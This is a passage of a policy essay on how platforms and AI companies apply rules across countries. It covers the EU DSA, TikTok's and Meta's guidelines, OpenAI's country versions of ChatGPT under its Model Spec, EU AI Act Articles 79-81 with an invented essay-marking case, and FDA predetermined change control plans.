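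Both judgments leave the decision about worldwide removal to national authorities, although they look like opposites. They differ mainly in what the company has to remove. Google had to remove links, which could lead to lawful pages that people could still find through other searches. Facebook had to remove the comment itself, which Austrian courts had found unlawful. But countries differ on what counts as an unlawful insult to a politician. American law protects much harsher abuse than Austrian law does, and a worldwide order would apply Austria's stricter standard to American readers.

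The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) later limited the reach of orders against illegal content. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, an order may cover only as much territory as is "strictly necessary to achieve its objective". A court that wants a comment removed worldwide should therefore be able to explain why a geoblock would not be enough. Sometimes it will have a good reason, since a defamatory post, like one of Grok's images, can harm its victim from abroad.

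### Why companies use one rule without being ordered to

Orders like these are rare. The House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* cites European Commission figures showing that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms. Removals ordered by authorities account for less than 0.001%. Companies therefore wrote most of the rules that cross borders.

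The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argues in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) that these rules have to be worldwide. It says that separate rules for each country would be prohibitively expensive and would force platforms to track where users are, which would threaten users' privacy. It adds that users could evade separate rules by disguising their location.

The privacy argument is weak for large platforms. To apply a rule that differs by country, a platform needs to know only the user's country, not their exact location, and internet addresses usually reveal the country. Google was already using them to choose which version of its search engine to show. Evasion matters more, but the standard in the Google judgment allows some of it. Cost is the best of the three arguments, especially for small companies, though the article the report cites to support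 it is about rules that differ between American states.

Companies also have good reasons to want one rule. TikTok told the Commission in 2024 that, in less than 90 minutes, it had found and removed 14 videos containing a fake audio recording of the British politician Keir Starmer, and stored copies so that its software could block new uploads. The recording was fake in every country, so checking each country's rules first would only have given it more time to spread.

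The same convenience tempts companies to treat value judgements as facts. In a paper on the planned DSA, TikTok warned that 27 different national versions of the law would be "unworkable". It also argued that harmful content is more open to debate than illegal content and depends more on context. The second point supports rules that vary between countries, but given its objection to 27 versions, TikTok is unlikely to want separate rules for each of the world's nearly 200 countries.

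### What TikTok's documents show

TikTok's Community Guidelines set worldwide rules for what people may post and what the app will recommend. A revised version took effect on 17 May 2024, and the majority's report presents it as proof that a European law made TikTok censor true information in the United States.

In a 2023 staff survey, TikTok said that the "primary motivation" for the next changes was to comply with the DSA. A March 2024 summary says that the company's lawyers had advised on the update and that it was "mainly related" to the DSA.

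Both sentences go on to mention transparency. The survey says TikTok also wanted the guidelines to show every enforcement action, and the summary says the update would ensure that all policies were "transparently reflected" there. The report quotes the first half of each sentence and leaves out the second. The omission matters because the DSA requires platforms to tell users what restrictions they impose, and a company can comply by publishing a rule it already enforces.

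TikTok's list of suggested changes supports this reading. Staff marked the missing information that they thought the company needed to add because of the DSA, including that software moderates nearly all comments, that TikTok limits who can comment on under-16s' posts, and that it bans whole devices. None of these suggestions would have restricted what anyone could say.

The update did add nine policies to the guidelines, but the summary says that TikTok had already launched them over the previous year.

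| Policy | What it covers | What TikTok does |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalising speech and behaviour | Coded statements that demean protected groups or make unequal treatment seem normal | Keeps it off the For You feed |
| Civic harm misinformation | Misinformation that undermines trust in the democratic process | Keeps it off the For You feed |
| Moderate harm misinformation | Misleading claims about moderate illnesses, media shown out of context, misrepresented scientific data | Keeps it off the For You feed |
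| Election misconduct | Calls to interfere in an election or disrupt a legitimate result | Removes it |
| Hacked materials | Confidential information obtained and shared without consent | Removes it |
| Weight management | Trade in harmful weight-loss products | Removes it |
| Disordered eating | Extreme weight loss | Keeps it off the For You feed and limits it to adults |
| Harmful body idealisation | Promotion of idealised body types | Keeps it off the For You feed and limits it to adults |
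| Overgeneralised mental health | For example, quizzes that claim to diagnose people | Spaces it out in the For You feed |

The majority mainly attacks the first three policies. It calls "public trust" too vague to define, but its quotation leaves out the rest of the phrase, which limits the rule to trust in "the integrity of the democratic process". Its objection to the rule on media shown out of context is better, because a genuine video with a misleading caption is partly true and people often disagree about which context matters. Under these three rules, posts stay up but are kept off the For You feed, where most users discover videos, so the author can lose most of the audience.

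None of this rules out European influence. The nine policies appeared around the time the DSA began to apply to TikTok. The law requires platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, among others, even when those risks come from lawful content, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue. TikTok may well have adopted some of the policies because of the law. But neither the survey nor the summary gives the reason for any particular policy, and the nine include rules on dieting products and mental health quizzes.

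TikTok also had an interest in crediting the DSA for its changes, even if it wanted them anyway, because the Commission can fine the company. In July 2023 TikTok showed the Commission its "refreshed" guidelines in a presentation about how well it had prepared for the law.

The documents also undermine the claim that platforms cannot vary their rules. One TikTok employee wanted the guidelines to explain how its policy actions "can differ from one region to another", because the company talked about this in public but had little it could cite. The majority's own report describes TikTok's internal guidance for Slovakia's 2023 election. TikTok (2025) has since revised the guidelines again, after consulting experts and organisations from more than 30 markets.

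### Pressure without an order

Other documents give better evidence that European officials tried to influence speech abroad. In November 2021 the Commission asked TikTok how it planned to fight disinformation about the vaccination of children "starting in the US". In May 2024, when TikTok asked whether a meeting with Commission vice-president Věra Jourová would mostly concern the EU, her office said she wanted to discuss preparations for both the European and American elections. That August, before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, another commissioner, Thierry Breton, warned the platform in a letter about "spillovers" into the EU. The Commission distanced itself from the letter.

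Companies can find it hard to ignore a regulator's question, even though it is not an order. In a 2023 email, a Google employee wrote that the company didn't "really have a choice" about joining the Commission's supposedly voluntary groups. The House Judiciary Committee is right to treat such contacts as pressure, but it overreaches when it treats every contact as a demand for worldwide censorship. For example, the Commission recommended "continuous review of community guidelines" at a 2025 workshop, and the committee's report inserts "global" in square brackets before "community guidelines", even though the dispute is about whether the advice applied outside the EU.

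In reply to an earlier majority report from the House Judiciary Committee, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), the Democratic members said that the DSA does not force companies to change their worldwide rules, and that a company can apply a moderation decision in Finland without applying it in the United States or Japan. They also disputed an example in which a Commission workshop supposedly treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the workshop's fictional scenario, the phrase appeared with a picture of a woman in a hijab labelled "Terrorist in disguise", and the person who posted it repeatedly harassed a 16-year-old girl.

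The Democrats are right about what the law requires, but their figures on removals do not rule out influence from regulators. If regulators' pressure shapes a platform's terms, posts removed under those terms will still count as the platform's own decisions. The Democrats acknowledge concern that companies may "voluntarily over-comply" to avoid fines.

*Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the findings of the February 2026 report "pure nonsense". Regnier said that Meta had made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and that almost 30% were reversed, which was possible only because of the DSA. A month later the House Judiciary Committee (2026) told TikTok that the Commission had offered no rebuttal. That is unfair, since the Commission had denied the charge.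 But Regnier's figures show only that the law helps Europeans challenge removals, not whether the Commission influenced rules that Americans live under.

Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Thomas that platforms had turned EU regulations into worldwide policy before, but that "this is their choice". The law does leave the choice to them, but in practice it is less free for a small company that cannot afford two sets of moderators, or for a company that suspects the regulator will judge it by its behaviour everywhere.

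### An American veto on foreign rules

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, wrote to technology companies about foreign demands to remove content or weaken encryption. He worried that they might apply foreign speech rules to Americans to simplify their work, even where the foreign government did not "technically require that". He reminded them of their obligations under American law and invited them to discuss this by 28 August.

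The FTC could not change the DSA, so it used the letter to warn companies against extending the law's effects to the United States. It relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson argued that Americans do not expect a platform to censor them to please a foreign power, so a company that does this may be deceiving them, particularly if it does not prominently disclose the reason. He added that applying a foreign government's requirements to people outside its territory might also be unfair.

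An obvious objection to the deception theory is that companies publish their rules. TikTok, for example, says that its guidelines apply to everyone on the platform. If the problem is that users do not know where a rule came from, the company can tell them and keep the rule. Applying the theory could therefore make guidelines more honest, which would be useful, but it would not keep foreign rules out.

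The unfairness theory could do that, but it is harder to prove. American law treats a practice as unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A company could argue that someone whose post is kept off a feed can use another platform, and that other users like the rule.

There is also a constitutional objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court explained that the First Amendment protects a platform's choice of which posts to show under its own standards, and that the government may not overrule that choice just to get a mix of opinions it prefers. The FTC could reply that a rule adopted under foreign pressure is not really the company's own. This is fair where a foreign government has made a specific demand, but companies usually have several reasons for a rule. As TikTok's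 documents show, it can be very hard to say whether a particular rule is European.

The letter also does some of the things the majority dislikes in the Commission's conduct. It tells companies that their lawful moderation "might" break a broadly worded law, then invites them to a meeting. A company that relaxed its hate speech rules as a result would be responding to pressure rather than a legal duty.

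The FTC and the majority are allies, but their positions are also hard to reconcile. The majority says that platforms cannot realistically apply different rules in different countries, while the FTC wants platforms to keep foreign rules away from Americans, which would require different rules in different countries. The two positions are consistent only if the aim is for Europe to drop its rules or for companies to ignore them. Even if the veto worked, it would protect only Americans, and a Kenyan whose post breaks a European rule would have no equivalent agency to complain to.

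### Meta's rules for an American debate

American norms also shape rules applied worldwide. When Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, it also relaxed its worldwide rules on hateful conduct. It said the old rules restricted too much debate about immigration and gender, and that people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress.

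Meta's new rules let users call gay or transgender people mentally ill or abnormal, which the company justified by citing political and religious debate. They also let users argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and make the same argument about gay people if they base it on religious belief.

Meta did not apply all the changes it announced that January in the same places.

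| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Looser rules on hateful conduct | Worldwide |
| Software stops looking for less serious violations, and Meta waits for users to report them | Worldwide |
| More political posts recommended to users | The United States first, and other countries soon afterwards |
| Community Notes replace fact-checking | The United States only |

Meta could limit a change to one country when it wanted to. When Brazil's government asked for an explanation, Meta said that fact-checking would continue there but confirmed that the new hateful-conduct rules applied. Brazil's attorney general's office replied that it was gravely concerned and that the rules could conflict with Brazilian law. Brazil's Supreme Court has treated homophobia as a crime since 2019.

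In April 2025 the Oversight Board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily, without following its usual procedure, and had not disclosed whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to study how the changes might harm gay and transgender people, especially where they were already at greater risk, and to report on this every six months. It also wanted Meta to check whether relying less on automated detection would have worse effects in countries in crisis.

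In decisions published the same day, most of the Board's members agreed with Meta that two American videos on these subjects could stay up. One criticised a transgender woman for using a women's toilet, and the other criticised a transgender girl for competing in girls' athletics. The Board's main complaint was about how Meta had made a worldwide change, and it was right about this. What American politicians say in Congress is a reasonable guide to what Americans should be able to discuss, but a poor guide to the danger the same words create in Uganda, where a 2023 law allows life imprisonment for gay sex and, in some cases, the death penalty.

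Meta's one good defence is that a permissive rule leaves other countries more room to set their own rules than a restrictive one. Meta can hide a type of post in Brazil if Brazil bans it, but no American law clearly obliges the company to restore legal posts that its own rules ban, which is why the FTC had to rely on consumer protection law. On this view, a worldwide rule should permit whatever any country wants to permit, and each country can then restrict it at home.

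Government requests to hide posts help only where the government wants to protect the people under attack. Uganda's government is unlikely to ask Meta to hide posts that call gay people mentally ill, and gay Ugandans cannot demand it themselves. Meta's old worldwide rule against such posts was their main protection, and they had no say when Meta changed it to suit an American debate.

### Telling a duty from a choice

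In these disputes, a company's reason for having a rule is easy to confuse with its reason for applying the rule everywhere. TikTok may have adopted some of its policies because of European pressure, but the DSA concerns risks in the EU and did not oblige TikTok to apply those policies in Texas. Meta chose to apply its new rules everywhere, though no law in any country required them.

The best way to tell why a company applies a rule worldwide is to ask what would happen if it limited the rule to the place it came from. If the company would break the law, as Facebook would by defying a worldwide order from an Austrian court, it has a legal duty. If it would break no law but has good reason to expect an investigation or a fine, it is under pressure. If it would only have to pay for more staff and software, it has chosen the worldwide rule for convenience.

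The health chatbot could face all of these. Country A's prescription law creates a legal duty there. The country's regulator then asks what the chatbot tells teenagers about contraception, mentions that it can impose fines, and also asks about users in Country C. To save on testing, the company applies both restrictions in every country.

A's prescription law does not apply to people in C, so they have no grounds to complain about it. They can object to the regulator's question about users in C, but only if they know about it, so the company should publish the letters in which regulators ask such questions. The company is responsible for the decision to use one version everywhere, so C's health ministry can fairly ask it to pay for a second version.

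## OpenAI's country versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI has published limits in advance on how far anyone may adapt ChatGPT for one country, whereas Meta and TikTok mostly decided rule by rule what to vary. The limits are part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme launched in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It offers governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, and OpenAI hoped to start with ten projects. The company said it aimed to spread "democratic AI", in coordination with the US government. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that people disagree about what that phrase means, and that countries choosing between American and Chinese systems would want to know how much OpenAI was willing to customise.

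OpenAI published a short policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, on 6 February 2026. Few countries can build a leading model themselves, so OpenAI proposes to adapt its shared model to local languages, laws and norms, within limits.

### Estonia, the Emirates and Chile

The policy names one pilot, in Estonia, where students use a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities. The policy gives no results and says only that OpenAI is exploring pilots with other countries.

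On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's use. It was expected to speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were still unsettled, so this shows what the UAE may have wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, and an investment firm that G42 backs owns shares in OpenAI.

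OpenAI's newer agreement with Chile is more modest. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would support the use of AI in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. These aims do not include a Chilean version of ChatGPT. The deal is non-binding and specifies no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

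### What stays the same and what can vary

The limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the rules around five values, including honesty and minimising harm, and adds guidance on social norms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A short list of "red-line principles" matters most for country versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this list unchanged, so the October 2025 wording (OpenAI, 2025) still applies.

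| Where it applies | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|
| Every deployment, including governments' versions | No help with severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance; no use for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life; protection of users' privacy |
| OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ordinary ChatGPT | Easy access to safety-critical information; openness about the important rules behind an answer; no localisation that overrides the binding rules, except to comply with the law |
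| Free to vary | Language, accent, tone, curriculum and other defaults |

Many deployments get only the promises in the top row. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and organisations that manage ChatGPT subscriptions for their members, to follow the consumer commitments, but does not require them to. It explains that the commitments may not make sense in every case and that users can always use ordinary ChatGPT instead.

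Both of the country versions described so far seem to belong to this group, since a school or university manages a ChatGPT Edu subscription and the Emirati version is for a government. The published rules do not require the strictest commitments to cover the products OpenAI has adapted for a country, though OpenAI may have promised more in its contracts. A student in a lesson, or a civil servant whose ministry allows only the official tool, also cannot easily switch to ordinary ChatGPT.

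The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from the developer (the business or ministry building on the model) and then those from the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which a developer or user can change only with an explicit instruction. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose.

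### Three requests from one government

Suppose the government of an invented Country D makes three requests about ordinary ChatGPT. It wants the chatbot to speak the national dialect and follow the school curriculum, to obey a new law against promoting homosexuality, and to change how it describes a day in 1974 when D's army fired on striking dockworkers.

OpenAI can grant the request about dialect and curriculum because both are allowed to vary between countries. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts an existing model through post-training, and that small adjustments can bring out a dialect already present in the model's training data.

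OpenAI can also obey the law, but it has to tell the user. Albergotti's example is a user who asks about gay rights and gets a message that the request violates local law. OpenAI's promise is more precise than that. Each response that omits something must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself, and ChatGPT must also identify anything it has added. A user in D who asks about the history of gay rights might get the parts that the law allows, followed by a notice that the answer leaves out current campaigns because of that law. The user then knows to look elsewhere, whereas DeepSeek-R1's stock answers about Taiwan gave users no reason to do so.

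The promise would be hard to keep if D's law also banned the notice, and harder still if the law covered safety-critical information, such as how gay men can protect themselves from HIV. The exception for legal compliance applies to the localisation rule, not to the promise of safety-critical information, so on a literal reading ChatGPT should still give the HIV advice. But the red-line principles do not specify what OpenAI would do if D threatened to block the service. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on obeying applicable law when it explains the purpose of root rules, which may strengthen D's position.

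OpenAI has to refuse only the request about 1974. Suppose historians working from hospital records count about 200 dead, while the government maintains that the army killed 12 armed rioters and wants ChatGPT to give only that figure. Under the policy, localisation can affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". ChatGPT may report the figure of 12 as the government's claim, next to the historians' estimate. A user may still ask it to argue the government's side, because the Spec lets the model take a side when asked. In that case, the person reading the answer has chosen a one-sided argument and knows that it is one.

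D's government could get round the refusal by passing a law that requires the official figure and then invoking the exception for legal compliance. The policy's sentence about the balance of facts has no such exception, so the most consistent response would be to omit the historians' estimate with a notice, or to add the official figure with a label. Either would be much better than an unannounced change, though people in D would still lose the estimate.

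It would be easier to leave ordinary ChatGPT unchanged. The education ministry could put the official account in the history curriculum and ask for a school version that teaches it, which would look like the harmless request about curriculum. Or it could build its own chatbot on OpenAI's model and explicitly tell it to give the figure of 12. Then only the rules for every deployment could prevent this, and someone would have to argue that the instruction amounts to large-scale manipulation. That argument would be reasonable for a chatbot that teaches every schoolchild in the country, but OpenAI would decide whether to accept it.

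### Who should write the minimum

The best argument for a fixed minimum is that a government and its people can have opposed interests. The dockworkers' families want the historians' estimate to stay available, and D's government is the most likely to want it removed. If OpenAI negotiated such points country by country, a government with enough money or users could get an exception, and one that was also an investor would have an extra advantage. A published rule lets the company refuse every government on the same terms. Most of this minimum is also uncontroversial, since few governments would publicly defend a right to use a chatbot for persecution.

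Only OpenAI can change this minimum. It revised the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, and it could revise the red-line principles too. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from many departments approves it. By the February 2025 update, OpenAI had consulted about 1,000 people in pilot studies, which it acknowledged did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In October 2026 it asked the public where they disagreed with the new version, which is useful but gives nobody outside the company a vote.

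This matters because the rules contain value judgements. OpenAI writes that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Human rights can conflict, as privacy and access to information did in the Google case. Objectivity also takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether to give the figure of 12 as much space as the figure of 200, mention it in passing, or warn that the evidence contradicts it.

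According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should encourage users aged 13 to 17 to involve parents or other trusted adults when credible risks arise. The parents' group in Country A and the school nurses in Country B would probably disagree about whether a fifteen-year-old's question about contraception is such a risk.

An elected parliament has a better claim than a company to settle questions like that, because voters can remove it, courts can review its laws, and its members live with the results. Estonian voters can't remove the people who approve the Model Spec. A country may also wonder whose interests the minimum serves. Under the 2025 programme, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so in what the company called "continued US-led AI leadership". A US Commerce Department export programme supports the Chilean agreement.

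A national government has a strong case for setting its own rules about teenagers, at least where it answers to voters. Its case is weak for deciding facts about what an army did, and weakest for removing the notice that content has been omitted. The notice doesn't stop a parliament from restricting anything, and a parliament that is willing to defend its law has little reason to hide the law's effects. OpenAI now only encourages the notice in school and government versions, and should require it there too. The objectivity rule is the hardest to settle, because governments have an interest in bending it and OpenAI has no special authority to define objectivity. Historians and journalists from the countries concerned could help write the rule and could hear complaints about how OpenAI applies it.

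A government that dislikes the minimum can also choose a Chinese model or adapt an open-weight model. Albergotti points out that users who dislike their government's restrictions can run an unrestricted model on their own computers, which limits how much a government can hide through any country version.

### Who can check, and where a correction goes

Outsiders can check some of this. The Spec is public, and in March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Anyone can also ask ordinary ChatGPT the same question in two countries and compare the answers. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing only the country in a request.

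An outsider who found a difference between versions could not tell why it arose. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or miss rare situations. A missing notice in D might therefore be a fault or a concession to the government. Reading OpenAI's instructions to the model would help, but the Spec says that even developers may not know these instructions exist. School and ministry versions, for which OpenAI's promises are weakest, are even harder to check because the tester first needs an account there.

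OpenAI has published even less about corrections. A teacher in Estonia might find that the students' version explains a step in dividing fractions wrongly, and that it gives students the answer when Estonian teachers would want it to give a hint. The mathematical error needs fixing in every country. Giving hints instead of answers is a matter of teaching style, so OpenAI could make that change only in Estonia or offer it to other countries too.

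The localisation policy has no procedure for telling these apart or for sending either to the shared model. It also gives Estonia no right to test or delay changes to the shared model before they reach students. The release notes report corrections to the shared models. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. No entry from then until August 2026 identifies a country version as the source of a correction.

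The gap matters because OpenAI builds each country version from the shared model. A new shared model can bring OpenAI's latest fixes to a country version, though OpenAI then has to check that the local changes still work. A fix made in one country version doesn't automatically reach the shared model or the other versions. If OpenAI corrected the explanation of fractions only in the Estonian version, students elsewhere would keep getting the wrong one until somebody in their own country complained or OpenAI added the correction to the shared model.

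## Two official procedures for spreading or refusing a correction

OpenAI has no published procedure for carrying a correction from one country's version of ChatGPT to another, but regulators have written procedures for parts of this problem. Under Articles 79 to 81 of the EU's AI Act, one country's restriction on an AI system can come to apply in all 27 member states. In the United States, makers of AI medical devices can ask the FDA to approve a range of updates in advance.

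### From one country's finding to the whole EU

Every EU country must appoint a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. If an authority has good reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* requires it first to evaluate the system against the whole AI Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.

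If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company responsible to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, unless another EU product law sets a shorter limit.

A company that complies has to correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU, including in countries that never complained. If the authority thinks the problem extends beyond its own territory, it tells the Commission and the other countries what it found and what it ordered. Articles 79 to 81 give those countries no period to object to a correction the company has accepted.

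If the company does not correct the system adequately, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or ban it in its own country, or to have it withdrawn or recalled. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other countries, describing the breach, the risk and the company's arguments.

Any other EU country's market surveillance authority may object to the measure within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on nudification tools. The Commission may also intervene if it thinks the measure breaks EU law. The company keeps its ordinary procedural rights but cannot trigger the review itself. Members of the public can complain to an authority about a system, but they can't object to a measure, and countries outside the EU have no role.

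If nobody objects in time, the Act treats the measure as justified, and the authorities must make sure that appropriate restrictions follow in their own markets "without undue delay".

If anyone objects, the Commission consults the company and the country that took the measure, then decides whether the measure is justified. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives the Commission six months to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Both periods run from the original notification, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves the Commission half the time. If it upholds the measure, every EU country must take appropriate restrictive measures, including any country that objected. If it rejects the measure, the first country must withdraw it.

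### An invented case with dates

Suppose a company launches a program in January 2028 that marks school essays, and schools in three EU countries, Countries A, B and C, use it. The Act classes programs that evaluate what pupils have learned as high-risk, which brings extra duties, including checks for bias.

Country A's authority finds that the program gives lower marks to pupils who speak another language at home, even when teachers consider their arguments equally good. It orders the company to stop the program from penalising unidiomatic phrasing. The company refuses because it thinks style should count. The table also shows the shorter deadlines that would apply if the program broke an outright prohibition.

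| Step | High-risk rules | Outright prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| A's authority orders the correction | 11 September 2028 | 11 September 2028 |
| Last day for the company to comply | 2 October 2028 | 2 October 2028 |
| A bans the program and notifies the others | 9 October 2028 | 9 October 2028 |
| Last day to object | 9 January 2029 | 8 November 2028 |
| Last day for the Commission to decide, if anyone objects | 9 April 2029 | 8 December 2028 |

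If B and C do nothing by 9 January, the ban stands and both must restrict the program too.

Now suppose B objects on 15 December. Its national exam awards marks for idiomatic writing, so B's authority thinks the program marks correctly. If the Commission sides with A, B must restrict a program its schools were happy with. If the Commission sides with B, A must lift its ban, though A's schools can still choose not to buy the program. A's ban stays in force during the dispute, because nothing in the three articles suspends it.

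The two countries disagree partly about facts and partly about values. If the program mistakes correct but unusual word order for an error, it is wrong in every country, but whether idiomatic writing deserves extra marks is a local value judgement. Article 81 makes the Commission give one answer to both questions, since it does not let A keep its ban while B goes on as before. The word "appropriate" may allow some flexibility. The Act mentions withdrawal only as an example of a restriction, so B might be able to argue that having a teacher check every mark is enough.

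B is in a weaker position if the company complies. Suppose the company retrains the program by 2 October to ignore unidiomatic phrasing. It must then make the same correction in B, unless B's version lacks the fault. B's examiners would find that the program no longer rewarded a skill they want to test, but B's authority would have no measure to object to. The local veto in these articles therefore works only when a company resists, and many companies will probably comply to avoid a ban.

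The order covers only systems supplied in the EU. A company that sells one version worldwide may still apply the correction in Kenya to save money, as the platforms often did with their content rules.

High-risk systems can also endanger people while complying with the Act. An authority can order corrections to these systems under Article 82, and the Commission then reviews the order whether or not another country objects. Automatic review is a better safeguard here than waiting for an objection, because the authority cannot point to a broken rule and has to rely more on its own judgement of the public interest.

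### Which systems the procedure reaches

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the omnibus, the July 2026 law that added the nudification ban, did not change the wording of Articles 79 to 81. These articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but the omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, so A's authority could not have used the articles against the essay program in 2026.

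The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start of the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as marking exams and sorting job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities can use the procedure mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content.

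Companies that launch a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new rules unless they significantly change its design. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030 even without such a change, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

This gives companies a reason to avoid large corrections. If the essay program had gone on sale to private schools in November 2027, redesigning it to remove the bias could have brought it under all the high-risk rules, while leaving the bias in would not have. Small corrections would not trigger those rules, but the company would have to judge how large a change the authorities would consider significant.

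The omnibus also moved supervision of many of the best-known systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office alone now supervises companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, such as ChatGPT. It is also responsible for AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

If Country A wants ChatGPT corrected, its authority has to send the AI Office a request with facts and reasons, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Country A can no longer ban the system first and wait for objections. Before restricting such a system in a country, the AI Office must notify that country's authority, but it doesn't need the authority's consent. National authorities still supervise other organisations that use these systems, such as a school that uses ChatGPT to mark essays.

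The AI Office is not solely responsible for medical devices, but Articles 79 to 81 still don't usually apply to them, because authorities use the equivalent procedure in medical device law where one exists. The AI Act's objection procedure might therefore not cover the health chatbot from the earlier example, either because the chatbot counts as a medical device or because its maker also built the model. The procedure covers the essay program only if its maker rents another company's model or has built a specialised one.

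### How much silence proves

No country appears to have publicly notified a ban under Article 79 by early December 2026, but supervision has begun. In September, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

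EU countries had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The other 19 countries may have had authorities that were missing from the list, and some have probably named their contact points since. But a country without a working authority cannot study a foreign ban and object to it within three months, let alone within 30 days.

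Even a well-staffed authority has little reason to spend weeks on a program that few of its schools use. After three months of silence, all 26 countries may agree with the ban, or few may have looked at it. The Act treats both cases the same. That is reasonable for a dangerous product, since waiting for 26 approvals could take years, but the silence does not prove that Europeans shared A's view about idiomatic writing.

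### Approving changes before anyone makes them

An American manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. By the end of 2024, the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through premarket approval, its strictest route, and their makers had filed 53,315 supplementary applications, or about 32 per device (Carvalho, 2025, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*). Frequent retraining of AI models could add many more.

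Since 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for a medical device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. Plans are optional. If the manufacturer and the FDA can't agree on one, the FDA can still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

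The FDA recommends three parts, which its staff explained in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

The description of modifications lists what the manufacturer intends to change. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples include improving accuracy by retraining on new data, accepting images from another source, and adapting the device to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. For each change, the plan states whether people or the software will make it, and whether it will be the same everywhere or differ from site to site.

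The modification protocol explains how, for each change, the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the new version. It also sets the scores a new version must reach. Because the FDA approves these scores in advance, the manufacturer cannot lower them after a disappointing test.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests will reduce those risks. It then does the same for all the changes combined, because two changes that are harmless alone can cause problems together. This happened with the safety patches when Arif and colleagues tried to attach more than one to a model.

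Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the new version passed the tests in the protocol. If either answer is no, the manufacturer will usually have to submit a new application.

One example in the FDA's guidance is an imaging system, supplied with a drug, that highlights possible cancers as a doctor examines a patient. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster if sensitivity (the share of cancers the system catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it doesn't highlight) stay above set levels. After retraining, the system processes images 20% faster and is statistically as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can release the update. The manufacturer then wants to sell a version for a different dose of the drug. It must apply again because the plan doesn't mention doses and the change could affect patients'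 safety.

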